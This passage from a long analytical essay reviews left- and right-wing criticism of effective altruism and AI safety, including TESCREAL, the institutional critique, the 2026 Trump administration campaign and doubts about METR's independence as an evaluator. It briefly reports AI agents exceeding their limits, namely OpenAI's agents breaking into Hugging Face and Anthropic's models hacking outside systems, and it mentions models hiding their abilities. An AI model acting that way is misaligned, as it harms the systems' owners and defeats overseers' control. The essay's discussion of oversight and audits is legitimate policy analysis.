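In 2024, Gebru and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, made a broader argument about seven ideologies that they regard as one bundle and call by the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want technology to give people much longer lives and new abilities. Extropians and cosmists hope that our descendants will settle space and create new kinds of minds. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.

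Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises the paper on a page titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*. According to DAIR, much of the effort to build AGI is based on ideas from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and the eugenicists' attitudes, including racism and ableism, remain widespread among people trying to build it. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary with the same title, traces the history. The first eugenicists, who followed Francis Galton, tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. Twentieth-century eugenicists then developed transhumanism, and from the 1990s genetic engineering offered a way to "improve" people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres find the same interest in ranking people by IQ in the later ideologies, along with overlapping members, the same billionaire donors and a shared story in which AI will bring either paradise or doom. They accept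 that many people who work on AGI don't hold these beliefs.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. The makers of a program that reads chest X-rays can test it on chest X-rays, but nobody can list everything that people will do with a system meant for every purpose, so nobody can design adequate tests for it. They conclude that engineers should build systems with a defined use. Häggström has a similar worry about testing, although he mainly fears extinction.

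Ozy Brennan replied in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk. Brennan thinks the label helps outsiders notice what people in Silicon Valley take for granted. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both believe that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from ours should spread through space. But Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets.

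Torres also fears that people who expect paradise will sacrifice almost anybody to reach it. Brennan answers that alarming thought experiments are normal in moral philosophy, and that every movement does the things Torres complains about, such as raising money and advising governments. The large EA funders still pay for malaria nets. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is about how likely AI is to kill us, and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". That goes too far, because for someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent, the choice between AI safety and malaria nets can depend entirely on whether future people count.

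An idea with a bad origin can still be sound. Galton also worked out the statistical ideas of regression and correlation while studying heredity, and researchers now use both to detect discrimination in AI systems. But a bad origin is a reason to look for assumptions that people have inherited without checking. One candidate is the idea that all minds fall on a single scale of intelligence. If an argument for AI risk depends on that scale, the history is a good reason to examine it.

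Some arguments for working on AI safety depend on transhumanist ideas much less than others. We can worry about the break-ins by OpenAI's agents without ranking anybody's intelligence. But the largest longtermist estimates count trillions of digital minds, an idea that comes from transhumanism. The criticism therefore has more force against those estimates than against the case based on people alive today.

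A survey could test the separate claim about attitudes, but it would have to compare what people who build AGI think about race and disability with what other engineers think. Gebru and Torres rely on quotations from well-known figures, which can't show how common a view is.

Brennan mostly discusses Torres, who has written more on the subject, and ends by attacking Torres's apparent wish to halt technological progress and economic growth. Halting them may be a bad idea, but that doesn't refute the history in the paper or answer the engineering argument.

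### Justice and institutions

Political thinkers from Mary Wollstonecraft to Martin Luther King have warned that charity can relieve the symptoms of poverty without addressing its causes. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan made this criticism of EA in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her 2015 review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* for the London Review of Books. She asks how anyone would calculate the expected value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary, and observes that the book avoids any diagnosis of global inequality and uses the word "oppression" only once. A post on the effective altruists' forum, *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*, called the review some of the most thoughtful criticism they had received from outside, and said that Srinivasan had talked to MacAskill at length before publishing it.

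An example with invented numbers shows what is at stake. A factory's waste makes 1,000 people in a town ill every year. For $50,000, a donor can buy water filters that prevent 500 illnesses, at $100 each. The same money would pay for a campaign with a 10 per cent chance of making the factory stop polluting for twenty years. The campaign prevents

10% × 20 × 1,000 = 2,000 illnesses

in expectation, at $25 each. But the donor can count the filters, and nobody has run a trial of the campaign. If she insists on good evidence she will buy filters every year, and the factory will go on polluting.

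The philosopher Brian Berkey replied to this "institutional critique" in a 2018 article, *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*. He argues that if changing institutions would do more good, effective altruists ought to support it, so the criticism is advice about how to apply their own principles. If it would do less good, it's hard to see why anyone should prefer it. If the campaign's chance of success were only 1 per cent, for example, it would prevent 200 illnesses on average, at $250 each, and a donor who still chose it would leave 300 more people ill on average.

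Some critics would choose it anyway. They would say the company is wronging the townspeople, who have a right to make it stop, and that outsiders should support them if they want to fight. Berkey's reply won't persuade someone who thinks justice matters independently of how much good it does, but it is stronger against critics who only want better results.

Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, agrees that effective altruists can live with the institutional critique. In *Letter to a Young Philosopher*, a talk that Oxford Public Philosophy published, she calls it the best known of three critiques and the "least threatening". The philosopher Brian Leiter disagreed in a 2021 post about her essay *Against 'Effective Altruism'* on his blog, Leiter Reports, where he called the institutional critique the really decisive one.

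Crary puts more weight on the philosophical objection that effective altruists try to judge the world from a detached standpoint, while some harms are visible only to people who are involved. Sexual harassment, for example, had no name until feminists gave it one in the 1970s. Researchers could not count it before then, so a charity evaluator could not have included it in its calculations. Effective altruists can therefore learn from movements like this, but a movement that needs money before anyone can measure its results will struggle to persuade them to fund it.

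Crary, Carol J. Adams and Lori Gruen developed the criticism in a 2023 collection, *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*. Many of its contributors work in animal advocacy, where EA donors have favoured campaigns with countable results, such as those to get companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Community groups and sanctuaries complain that this preference leaves them short of money. We could test their complaint by comparing what the two kinds of work have achieved over twenty or thirty years, although the critics and the donors might still disagree about what to count.

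Effective altruists pay for alignment research although nobody can measure its effect on the risk of extinction, which answers the charge that they fund only what they can measure. A better criticism is that if they are willing to guess the odds of preventing an AI takeover, they can also guess the odds that a trade union or a new law would make AI companies behave better. They could also estimate the effect of Srinivasan's revolutionary, which is hardly more difficult to quantify than the effect of superintelligence.

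In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a September position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group based in Berlin and Zurich, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously but reject AGI as the sole focus of the debate. They object that longtermists combine experts' guesses with enormous future populations, which makes any concern for the rights of people alive today look unimportant. Thorstad's corrections reduce this problem, and it doesn't arise for someone who counts only living people. The point about rights remains, but the contractualist and rights-based arguments for AI safety already accept it.

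Loi and colleagues also think that longtermists overlook dangers with complicated causes. In their example, violations of human rights erode democracy, weaker democracies fail to cooperate, and the world can't deal with an existential threat. The usual arithmetic can represent such a sequence. If each of the three steps had a 20 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole sequence would be 0.8 per cent, about twice the tournament superforecasters' estimate for extinction from AI. The 20 per cent figure is made up, but few longtermists have tried to find a better one.

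The critics' complaint about "technological determinism" is less convincing. It applies to executives who announce that AGI is coming and ask only how to prepare. But the critics also cite an article in which Yudkowsky called for shutting down AI development, and someone who thought AGI was inevitable would have no reason to ask for that.

### Who decides

People disagree about humanity's potential, and so about what counts as an existential risk. Suppose everyone lived in peace on Earth for a million years but never settled space. Most people would call that a success, but someone who hoped to fill the galaxy might call it a catastrophe. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had both worked on existential risk, argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the field's leading approach combined the study of extinction with a techno-utopian picture of the future that few people share. They wanted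 researchers to separate the two, and to let a much wider public judge which risks to take and what to give up to avoid them.

Cremer and Kemp worried partly that a few people who believe the whole future is at stake may recommend extreme measures, such as global surveillance, without giving the people being watched a say. Cremer later wrote that colleagues had urged them not to publish, and that some feared the paper would cost them funding. This is only her account of a single paper, but we would expect such pressure in a field with few donors.

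Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had led the White House's science office, argued in *Science* in 2023 that no group of experts should decide alone which harms matter or whose values a "safe" AI system should follow. An AI that did exactly what its makers wanted could still harm people they had not consulted.

Silva and Oduro tried to measure who gets left out of safety research. Of the 2,182 papers they classified as safety research, 11 per cent mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Among ethics papers, 1.8 per cent named Black communities, and at that rate about 40 safety papers would have done so.

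Part of this follows from their definitions. They assigned most research on social bias in language models to ethics, so a paper on whether a chatbot insults Black users would usually not have counted as safety. They acknowledge the problem and offer other measures. Among the 254 papers focused on race that Silva and Oduro examined, only three described the harm in the language of safety. Some of the 254 were about safety techniques, such as filters for toxic language that penalise speakers of African American English. Engineers who install such a filter to make a chatbot safe make it worse for those speakers, and a safety researcher who reads only safety papers might never find out. But Silva and Oduro read only titles and abstracts and, like Roytburg and Miller, left out preprints and forum posts.

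They also found, awkwardly for both sides, that only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, were mainly about scheming, control, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. Most of the safety papers were about interpretability, training models to behave, or trying to make them misbehave. This work may help prevent a catastrophe, but the papers don't support the idea that speculation about doom has taken over the main conferences.

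The companies' own safety policies are a better example of a small group deciding for everyone. Silva and Oduro point out that companies write these policies internally, and that most of the policies require action when a model could help build a biological weapon but not when it discriminates. The two exceptions are the chipmaker Nvidia, which sends cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee, and Cohere, whose policy covers discriminatory results in ordinary use.

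Defenders of the field can say that somebody has to notice a danger first. A few scientists warned about climate change before the public took any interest, and they were right. The opinion that extinction would be bad isn't eccentric either. This is a fair defence of raising the alarm, but it doesn't entitle the people who raise it to decide what everyone else should sacrifice.

Governments could find out what the public would choose by convening citizens' assemblies, whose members would hear from both camps and then divide an imaginary budget between present and future harms. The participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments were more worried about present harms, so an assembly might well give those more money. But it might give future harms more than the critics expect, because the participants also thought that an existential disaster, if it happened, would have about as much impact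 as present harms, and they had not heard any arguments about what to do. An assembly in one rich country would still leave out most of the people at risk.

### A left-wing case for AI safety

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested in 2017 that Silicon Valley's fear of superintelligence reflected its own behavior. In one popular story, an AI told to pick strawberries covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought technology companies behave the same way when they pursue growth at any cost, and that executives imagined such a machine because they couldn't imagine anything else.

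Chiang meant this as a reason to worry about capitalism instead of AI, but a socialist can use it as a reason to worry about both. If companies already pursue profit at other people's expense, they are especially unfit to build machines nobody can control. The journalist Garrison Lovely made a similar argument in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a 2024 article for the socialist magazine Jacobin. He thought the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety hid a larger conflict between very rich companies, which want to make AI more powerful and profitable, and both groups of critics, who want to restrain them.

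On this view, uncontrolled AI is a case of capital escaping democratic control. Competition keeps any one company from slowing down, as the "Pacing the Frontier" letter complained. Voters have little say, and at Anthropic the founders can outvote all the other shareholders. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Investors can use such a definition to work out when they will be paid, but it doesn't help the public judge whether the system is safe.

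The left also has its own reason to fear very capable AI, even if its owners keep it under control. Workers can bargain because employers need them, and they have won shorter hours and safer factories by threatening to strike. A strike would not threaten an owner whose machines could do all the work. Senator Bernie Sanders, the best-known socialist in American politics, warned in 2025 that AI would replace workers and that people might lose control of it.

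Left-wing critics needn't treat warnings about extinction as advertising. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Executives may talk about extinction to make their technology sound impressive, but Hinton had no product to promote when he left Google.

Public ownership would solve only part of the problem. The Chernobyl disaster happened at a state-owned reactor. A government that owned its country's AI laboratories could still race against another government, and its engineers would still not know how to tell whether a system was deceiving them. Democratic control is valuable because it gives people the power to stop or slow down, but they also need research to know when to use that power.

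### Common policies

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms AI does now can make other existential risks worse. For example, if AI-generated lies have destroyed a country's trust in the news, fewer people will believe health warnings when a pandemic begins. Someone who worries only about extinction would therefore have a reason to work on misinformation, which is usually a subject for AI ethics.

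The two camps have supported the same bill. The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic dangers, and protected employees who reported problems. Its supporters included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women, as well as AI safety groups. Newsom objected that it ignored smaller, specialised models, which could be just as harmful. Many people in AI ethics would agree with him about those models, and could have asked for a broader law.

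Whistleblower protection is probably the easiest policy for critics on the left and AI safety advocates to support together. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI's contracts discouraged staff from telling the authorities about safety risks. Such a contract could stop an engineer from reporting a racist hiring tool as easily as it could stop one from reporting a model that hides its abilities.

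Independent audits would also serve both groups, because an inspector needs access to a model whether she is looking for discrimination or deception. So would a duty to report serious incidents, and laws that make companies pay for the damage they do. A regulator could write one licence that requires engineers to define what a system is for and test it before release, as Gebru and Torres want, and requires developers to show first that the risk is small, as Häggström wants.

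Even the most drastic policy has supporters on both sides. According to Brennan, Torres favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and MIRI wants governments to stop frontier development for a very long time. Torres and MIRI would disagree about almost everything else, including what the future should look like if they succeeded.

Shared laws don't remove every conflict over resources. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which might improve fairness a lot but do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. A regulator with ten inspectors would still have to decide how many should work on each problem.

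## Critics on the right and in the technology industry

Left-wing critics have written about effective altruism for more than a decade, mostly in essays and academic papers. Attacks from the right came later, from people with far more power. In September 2026 the Trump administration, already hostile to the movement, began campaigning publicly against it.

### How the movement became a target

In early 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Defense Department, told Anthropic to lift its restrictions on military use of its models or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that AI controls without a human. Hegseth attacked effective altruism by name during the dispute, and *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his complaint about its "sanctimonious rhetoric". *The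 Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control*, published in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, blamed the dispute on executives who believe they have "superior moral reasoning".

In May David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council on technology, persuaded Trump by phone to drop an order that would have tightened oversight of new models. *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*, in The Daily Beast, relays this account from the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's breach in July and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter followed. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the industry to slow down.

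Trump responded within two days, telling Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, on 14 September that "the whole thing is a hoax". An X account belonging to the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". Sacks had described organisations linked to EA as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose rules would handicap the United States. Scribner (2026) reported all this for Axios on 15 September in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in Semafor that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy, in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*.

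*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported on 24 September that a memo had begun to circulate in the White House that week. Its author, a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work at the White House, claimed that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and called Amodei's family ties to the movement "the Anthropic knot".

Some details changed in later coverage. In *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, a report for the Spanish agency EFE, Yáñez-Richards (2026) wrote that the memo attacked a "globalist and cultish" ideology. In the Axios story, "cultish" is the reporters' summary, and "globalist" comes from an unnamed person close to the administration who was talking about Amodei. By November, AFP was calling the document simply a White House memo, in a story Khaleej Times published as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*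 (2026).

EA was a convenient target. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of the movement leaned left, 75 per cent were white and the average age was 32. Some members favour open borders. Mocking such people is easier than arguing with the wider public, many of whom also worry about AI. In a recent Politico poll, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

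Much of the coverage contains no argument to answer. The New York Post ran a story about Nate Soares's romantic partner that barely discussed Soares's work, according to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026). But some of the critics also make arguments, which readers can judge separately from the personal coverage.

### Loyalty to one's own people

The memo says EA puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". This is literally false, because counting everyone equally doesn't put foreigners above citizens, but the real target is equal counting itself. A father who gave his daughter's dinner to a hungrier child abroad would be a bad father. Many people think similarly about a government that treats its citizens as just 4 per cent of the world's population, roughly the American share.

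Singer replied in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, the Spanish version of a Project Syndicate column. He had at first thought the Defense Department's slogan was satire, and he asked how an administration that set up a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness. He also cited GiveWell's estimate that its donors have given more than $2.6 billion to the charities it recommends, and that this will save more than 340,000 lives.

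That works out at about $7,600 a life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for preventing one American death is $11.8 million, about 1,500 times as much. A donor who could save either life at those prices could value a fellow American a thousand times as highly as a foreigner and still do more good, by her own standards, by sending the money abroad.

A critic can answer that loyalty to family can't be weighed against benefits to strangers. The father wouldn't trade his daughter's dinner for a thousand dinners elsewhere, and no figure from GiveWell will change his mind. This view conflicts with EA's definition, but less than it seems to, because EA doesn't require any particular level of sacrifice. The father can feed his family first and then ask which charity would do the most good with what he has left.

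Loyalty to one's own country does little to weaken the argument for AI safety. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill every American, and Shulman and Thornley counted only American lives when they recommended that the government spend more on preventing catastrophes. A nationalist who dismisses the 10²⁴ future people, the shrimp and the digital minds still has a reason to want AI systems that people can control.

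### A vanguard with probabilities

On X in September, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color carried his remarks at length in Spanish. Sankar argued that AI safety advocates are a new vanguard who claim special knowledge of where humanity is probably going, much as Lenin's party claimed to know where history was inevitably going, and that both conclude that an enlightened few must restrict everybody else for their own good.

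The word "probably" matters more than he allows. The highest risk estimate from Carlsmith's reviewers was almost four million times the lowest, which suggests they were not following a party line. Sacks is closer to the old vanguard when he treats technology's course as inevitable. Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, quotes him as saying that trying to stop it "is like ordering the tides to stop". Trump also made a forecast when he told Huang that the robots would not take over, and if he is wrong, people who never believed him will suffer too.

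Still, the spread of estimates helps Sankar in another way, because experts who disagree so widely can't expect anyone to halt an industry on their word alone. They need some other authority, and the employees who signed the July letter seem to have understood this, since they asked the American government to act. A law isn't rule by a vanguard just because experts suggested it, provided that voters can remove the politicians who passed it.

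Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is a harder case, because nobody elected Anthropic. A supplier can normally refuse a job, and the customer goes elsewhere. But if only two or three companies can make something a country needs for its defence, their refusals start to have the effect of laws. The Dossier adds that Anthropic had loosened its own safety policy shortly before the dispute because of competition, which made its principles look selective. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's consistency, but relaxing one promise doesn't oblige a company to relax two more.

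### Growth, cures and China

Sacks added that since the technology is coming anyway, "we might as well be the leader". The administration fears that China will overtake American companies if they slow down. According to Forlini, it also worries about the stock market, which AI companies have lifted. Opponents of delay can also point to the patients who would die waiting for cures, who are central to Barnett and Bostrom's calculations.

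We can compare the economic cost with the risk, using an invented growth figure. Suppose advanced AI would add one percentage point a year to American growth. A year's delay would then leave the country about 1 per cent poorer in every later year, which is $300 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. At the 7 per cent discount rate that Shulman and Thornley use, the loss is worth

$300 billion / 0.07 ≈ $4.3 trillion

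today. They value a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe at $1.27 trillion before discounting, counting Americans only. A year's delay would therefore pay for itself if it lowered the risk by more than about a third of a percentage point. If AI would add three points to growth, the delay would have to lower the risk by a full point. Someone who thinks the total risk is 0.38 per cent would reject the delay in the second case and probably in the first.

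The race with China complicates this, because a delay on one side may not reduce the risk. How much the race matters depends on whether the winner can control what it builds. If advanced AI will obey its owner, a Chinese lead would be dangerous and the Americans have good reason to keep theirs. If nobody knows how to make it obey, whichever country builds it first will be the first to lose control of it. Even then, a lead is useful because it leaves time for safety research. With a twelve-month lead, American companies could devote nine months to that research and still be three months ahead. But nobody can measure the lead, and a government that overestimated it would slow down for too long and lose it.

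An agreement with China would avoid the problem if each side could check that the other was keeping it. Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council in September that no state or company could manage the risks alone, as Yáñez-Richards reported. The tools for such an agreement don't exist yet, so the signatories of the July letter wanted governments to develop them. Sacks's side can reasonably doubt that the tools will ever exist, but that doubt is a reason to start building them early.

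Some people in Silicon Valley also want to hurry so that human consciousness can spread through the galaxy. Mother Jones describes this view as an offshoot of EA. Like longtermists, they give moral weight to the vast number of people who could live in the future. Bostrom's 2003 calculation implies that they should care far more about reaching that future safely than about reaching it soon. The memo's dismissal of "future hypothetical people" would presumably require rejecting their view as well.

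### Who gains from the warnings

Michael told Fox that EA was behind a "coordinated campaign to scare people" into decisions that would benefit established AI companies. Townhall's *Dario Amodei Wants His Woke Globalist Friends to Police AI* (2026) similarly warns that new federal rules could give OpenAI, Anthropic and other rich companies a "government-certified monopoly".

Regulation can favour large AI companies over small ones. If a licence cost $20 million a year, Anthropic could easily afford it, while a start-up with ten employees would close. Legislators can avoid this by exempting small developers, as California's 2024 bill did by covering only the largest models. The cost of such a law falls mainly on the companies that Michael suspects of wanting it.

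The incumbents don't agree with one another either. According to The Daily Beast, Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg backed Sacks in opposing government scrutiny, and Elon Musk lobbied against creating an industry-funded regulator. Sacks has kept financial ties to a venture capital firm with extensive stakes in AI. Nearly everyone with influence over the policy stands to gain or lose money by it, so financial interest is as much a reason to doubt the reassurances about AI as the warnings.

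Townhall favors enforcing existing laws, since fraud is still fraud when a company commits it with AI. That is sensible for a chatbot that cheats customers, but laws against hacking did not stop OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face. Courts also mostly deal with damage after it happens, which would not help with extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, tried to prove that the campaign was coordinated. It traced links to EA among the people who organised the July letter, those who investigated the breach and those who publicised Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Its best evidence is that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X, from an account less than a week old. He had evidently planned the publicity, as people who resign in protest often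 do. Other evidence is much weaker, such as several researchers having accounts on the EA Forum. None of it suggests that anybody staged the breach, which OpenAI itself disclosed. The newspaper also concedes that a slowdown might reduce the risk.

### METR's independence

The most serious version of the charge is about who checks the companies. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "employee-like access" so they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and named METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, as an example. Anthropic immediately committed to the plan. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also just engaged METR for eight weeks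 to investigate four incidents in which its models had hacked outside systems.

The New York Post promoted its 16 September cover story by calling METR's staff "super-woke globalists", but the personal ties it reported are more useful. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano led. He had shared a house with Amodei, worked with him at OpenAI and held an early position on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. According to The Stanford Review, Ajeya Cotra of METR is married to Christiano and used to work for Coefficient Giving.

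The best-argued case against METR comes from Gyges (2026), a blogger with no evident party loyalty. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* begins with METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges observes that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

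Critics have less to object to in METR's funding. METR reports that it has never taken funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. This rule used to be looser. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's head, Beth Barnes, had said that it was open to gifts from some of those employees and was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR still accepts free use of the companies' models, which Gyges thinks is worth millions of dollars. Its supporters include the Pew and Packard foundations, but also the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, gives money. Gyges traces another $10 million to a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient funded, and suspects that Coefficient meant the money for METR, but admits to having no proof.

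All this gives METR's staff reasons to go easy on Anthropic, but nobody has produced a case in which they did. Critics describe METR as both alarmist and too friendly to Anthropic, and it could be both. An evaluator who came from EA might exaggerate the danger of AI in general and still trust Anthropic more than she should, because its founders share many of her values. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation of OpenAI's breach in August, but OpenAI is Anthropic's rival. A frank report on Anthropic's own four incidents would be better evidence of METR's impartiality. An even better test would be for METR and an unconnected government team to examine the same model without seeing each other's results.

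Gyges's remaining objections don't depend on personal ties between METR and Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has 5,300, so even if METR's whole staff did nothing else, each person would have to watch about 150 people. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR has openly acknowledged this sort of limit before. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that nobody should describe METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit, because secrecy agreements left METR no right to tell outsiders what it found.

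An inspector the companies couldn't dismiss would address most of these complaints. Gyges thinks Anthropic could at least have signed a contract giving a real auditor enforceable powers. But Townhall opposes a federal regulator, and Trump turned down the one the industry would have funded. If critics reject METR because it is too close to Anthropic, and a public agency because it is the government, the companies are left to check themselves.

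### The movement's replies

People at Anthropic have mostly responded by distancing themselves from EA. Curi and Caputo quote Daniela Amodei saying "I don't identify with that terminology" and Askell saying that EA is "not a theme of the organization". These denials have not satisfied critics who have seen the list of Anthropic's ties to EA, and they don't affect whether the warnings about AI are true.

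EA organisations responded by explaining themselves. In November Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that EA's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and that the attention was an opportunity. He said it was false to equate EA with AI safety, because global health had received much more money for many years. In 2017, for example, Open Philanthropy spent nearly three times as much on global health and development as on AI. His answer rebuts the caricature of EA as a doomsday cult, but it is a weaker reply to critics who do not object to the global health work and oppose only EA's influence on AI policy.

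Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that EA has no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". A movement without a leader is unlikely to have organized the campaign Michael described. But outsiders also can't find anybody to hold responsible, which is much of what critics on both sides dislike about EA.

### Conservatives who want safeguards

White House officials also disagree about AI safety. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, met other officials almost daily for months because they were worried about the lack of safeguards, according to The Daily Beast. They persuaded Trump to sign a weaker version of the order that Sacks had stopped. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, later joined them in asking for stronger oversight. In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended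 version of his FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach.

National security is the easiest conservative argument to make after that breach. Agents that ignore their limits and break into companies could also break into a power station, and weapons that the military can't control are useless to it. An official can accept this argument without thinking about the distant future or caring more about foreigners than Sankar does.

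Another argument appeals to family. Smith notes that the policy framework the administration published in March lists child protection among its seven priorities. The administration therefore already accepts that the state may restrict AI companies to protect children. A parent who wants her son protected from a harmful chatbot can also want him protected from a system that might kill him. Religious conservatives can add Pope Leo's teaching that every person is irreplaceable, which forbids accepting deaths in order to win a race.

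Conservatives also have an older reason to care about future people. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman whom many conservatives regard as their founder, described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those who are yet to be born. Someone who agrees with him has duties to future people that don't depend on expected-value calculations, and will be wary of changing everything at once. Ord's worry that we might betray ten thousand generations of ancestors belongs to this tradition more than to utilitarianism.

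### What left and right have in common

Sankar and the left-wing critics Cremer and Kemp would agree on little else, but they all object to a small group deciding which risks everyone must worry about. Both camps also distrust impartial calculation. Crary thinks it misses wrongs that only the people involved can see, and the memo's author thinks it misses what Americans owe to one another.

Critics on the left mainly fear the companies, so they ask for licences, audits and, in Torres's case, a moratorium. Critics on the right fear regulators and China more than they fear the companies, so most want the companies left free to build. The two groups also disagree about which harms are real. Gebru considers an audit for racial bias a basic safeguard, while the administration's order on "woke AI" treats much of the work against bias as ideology.

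A left-wing critic and Townhall could both argue for replacing METR, and for some of the same reasons. The left-wing critic would want a public agency whose inspectors could close a laboratory, while Townhall would leave the job to the courts and the market.
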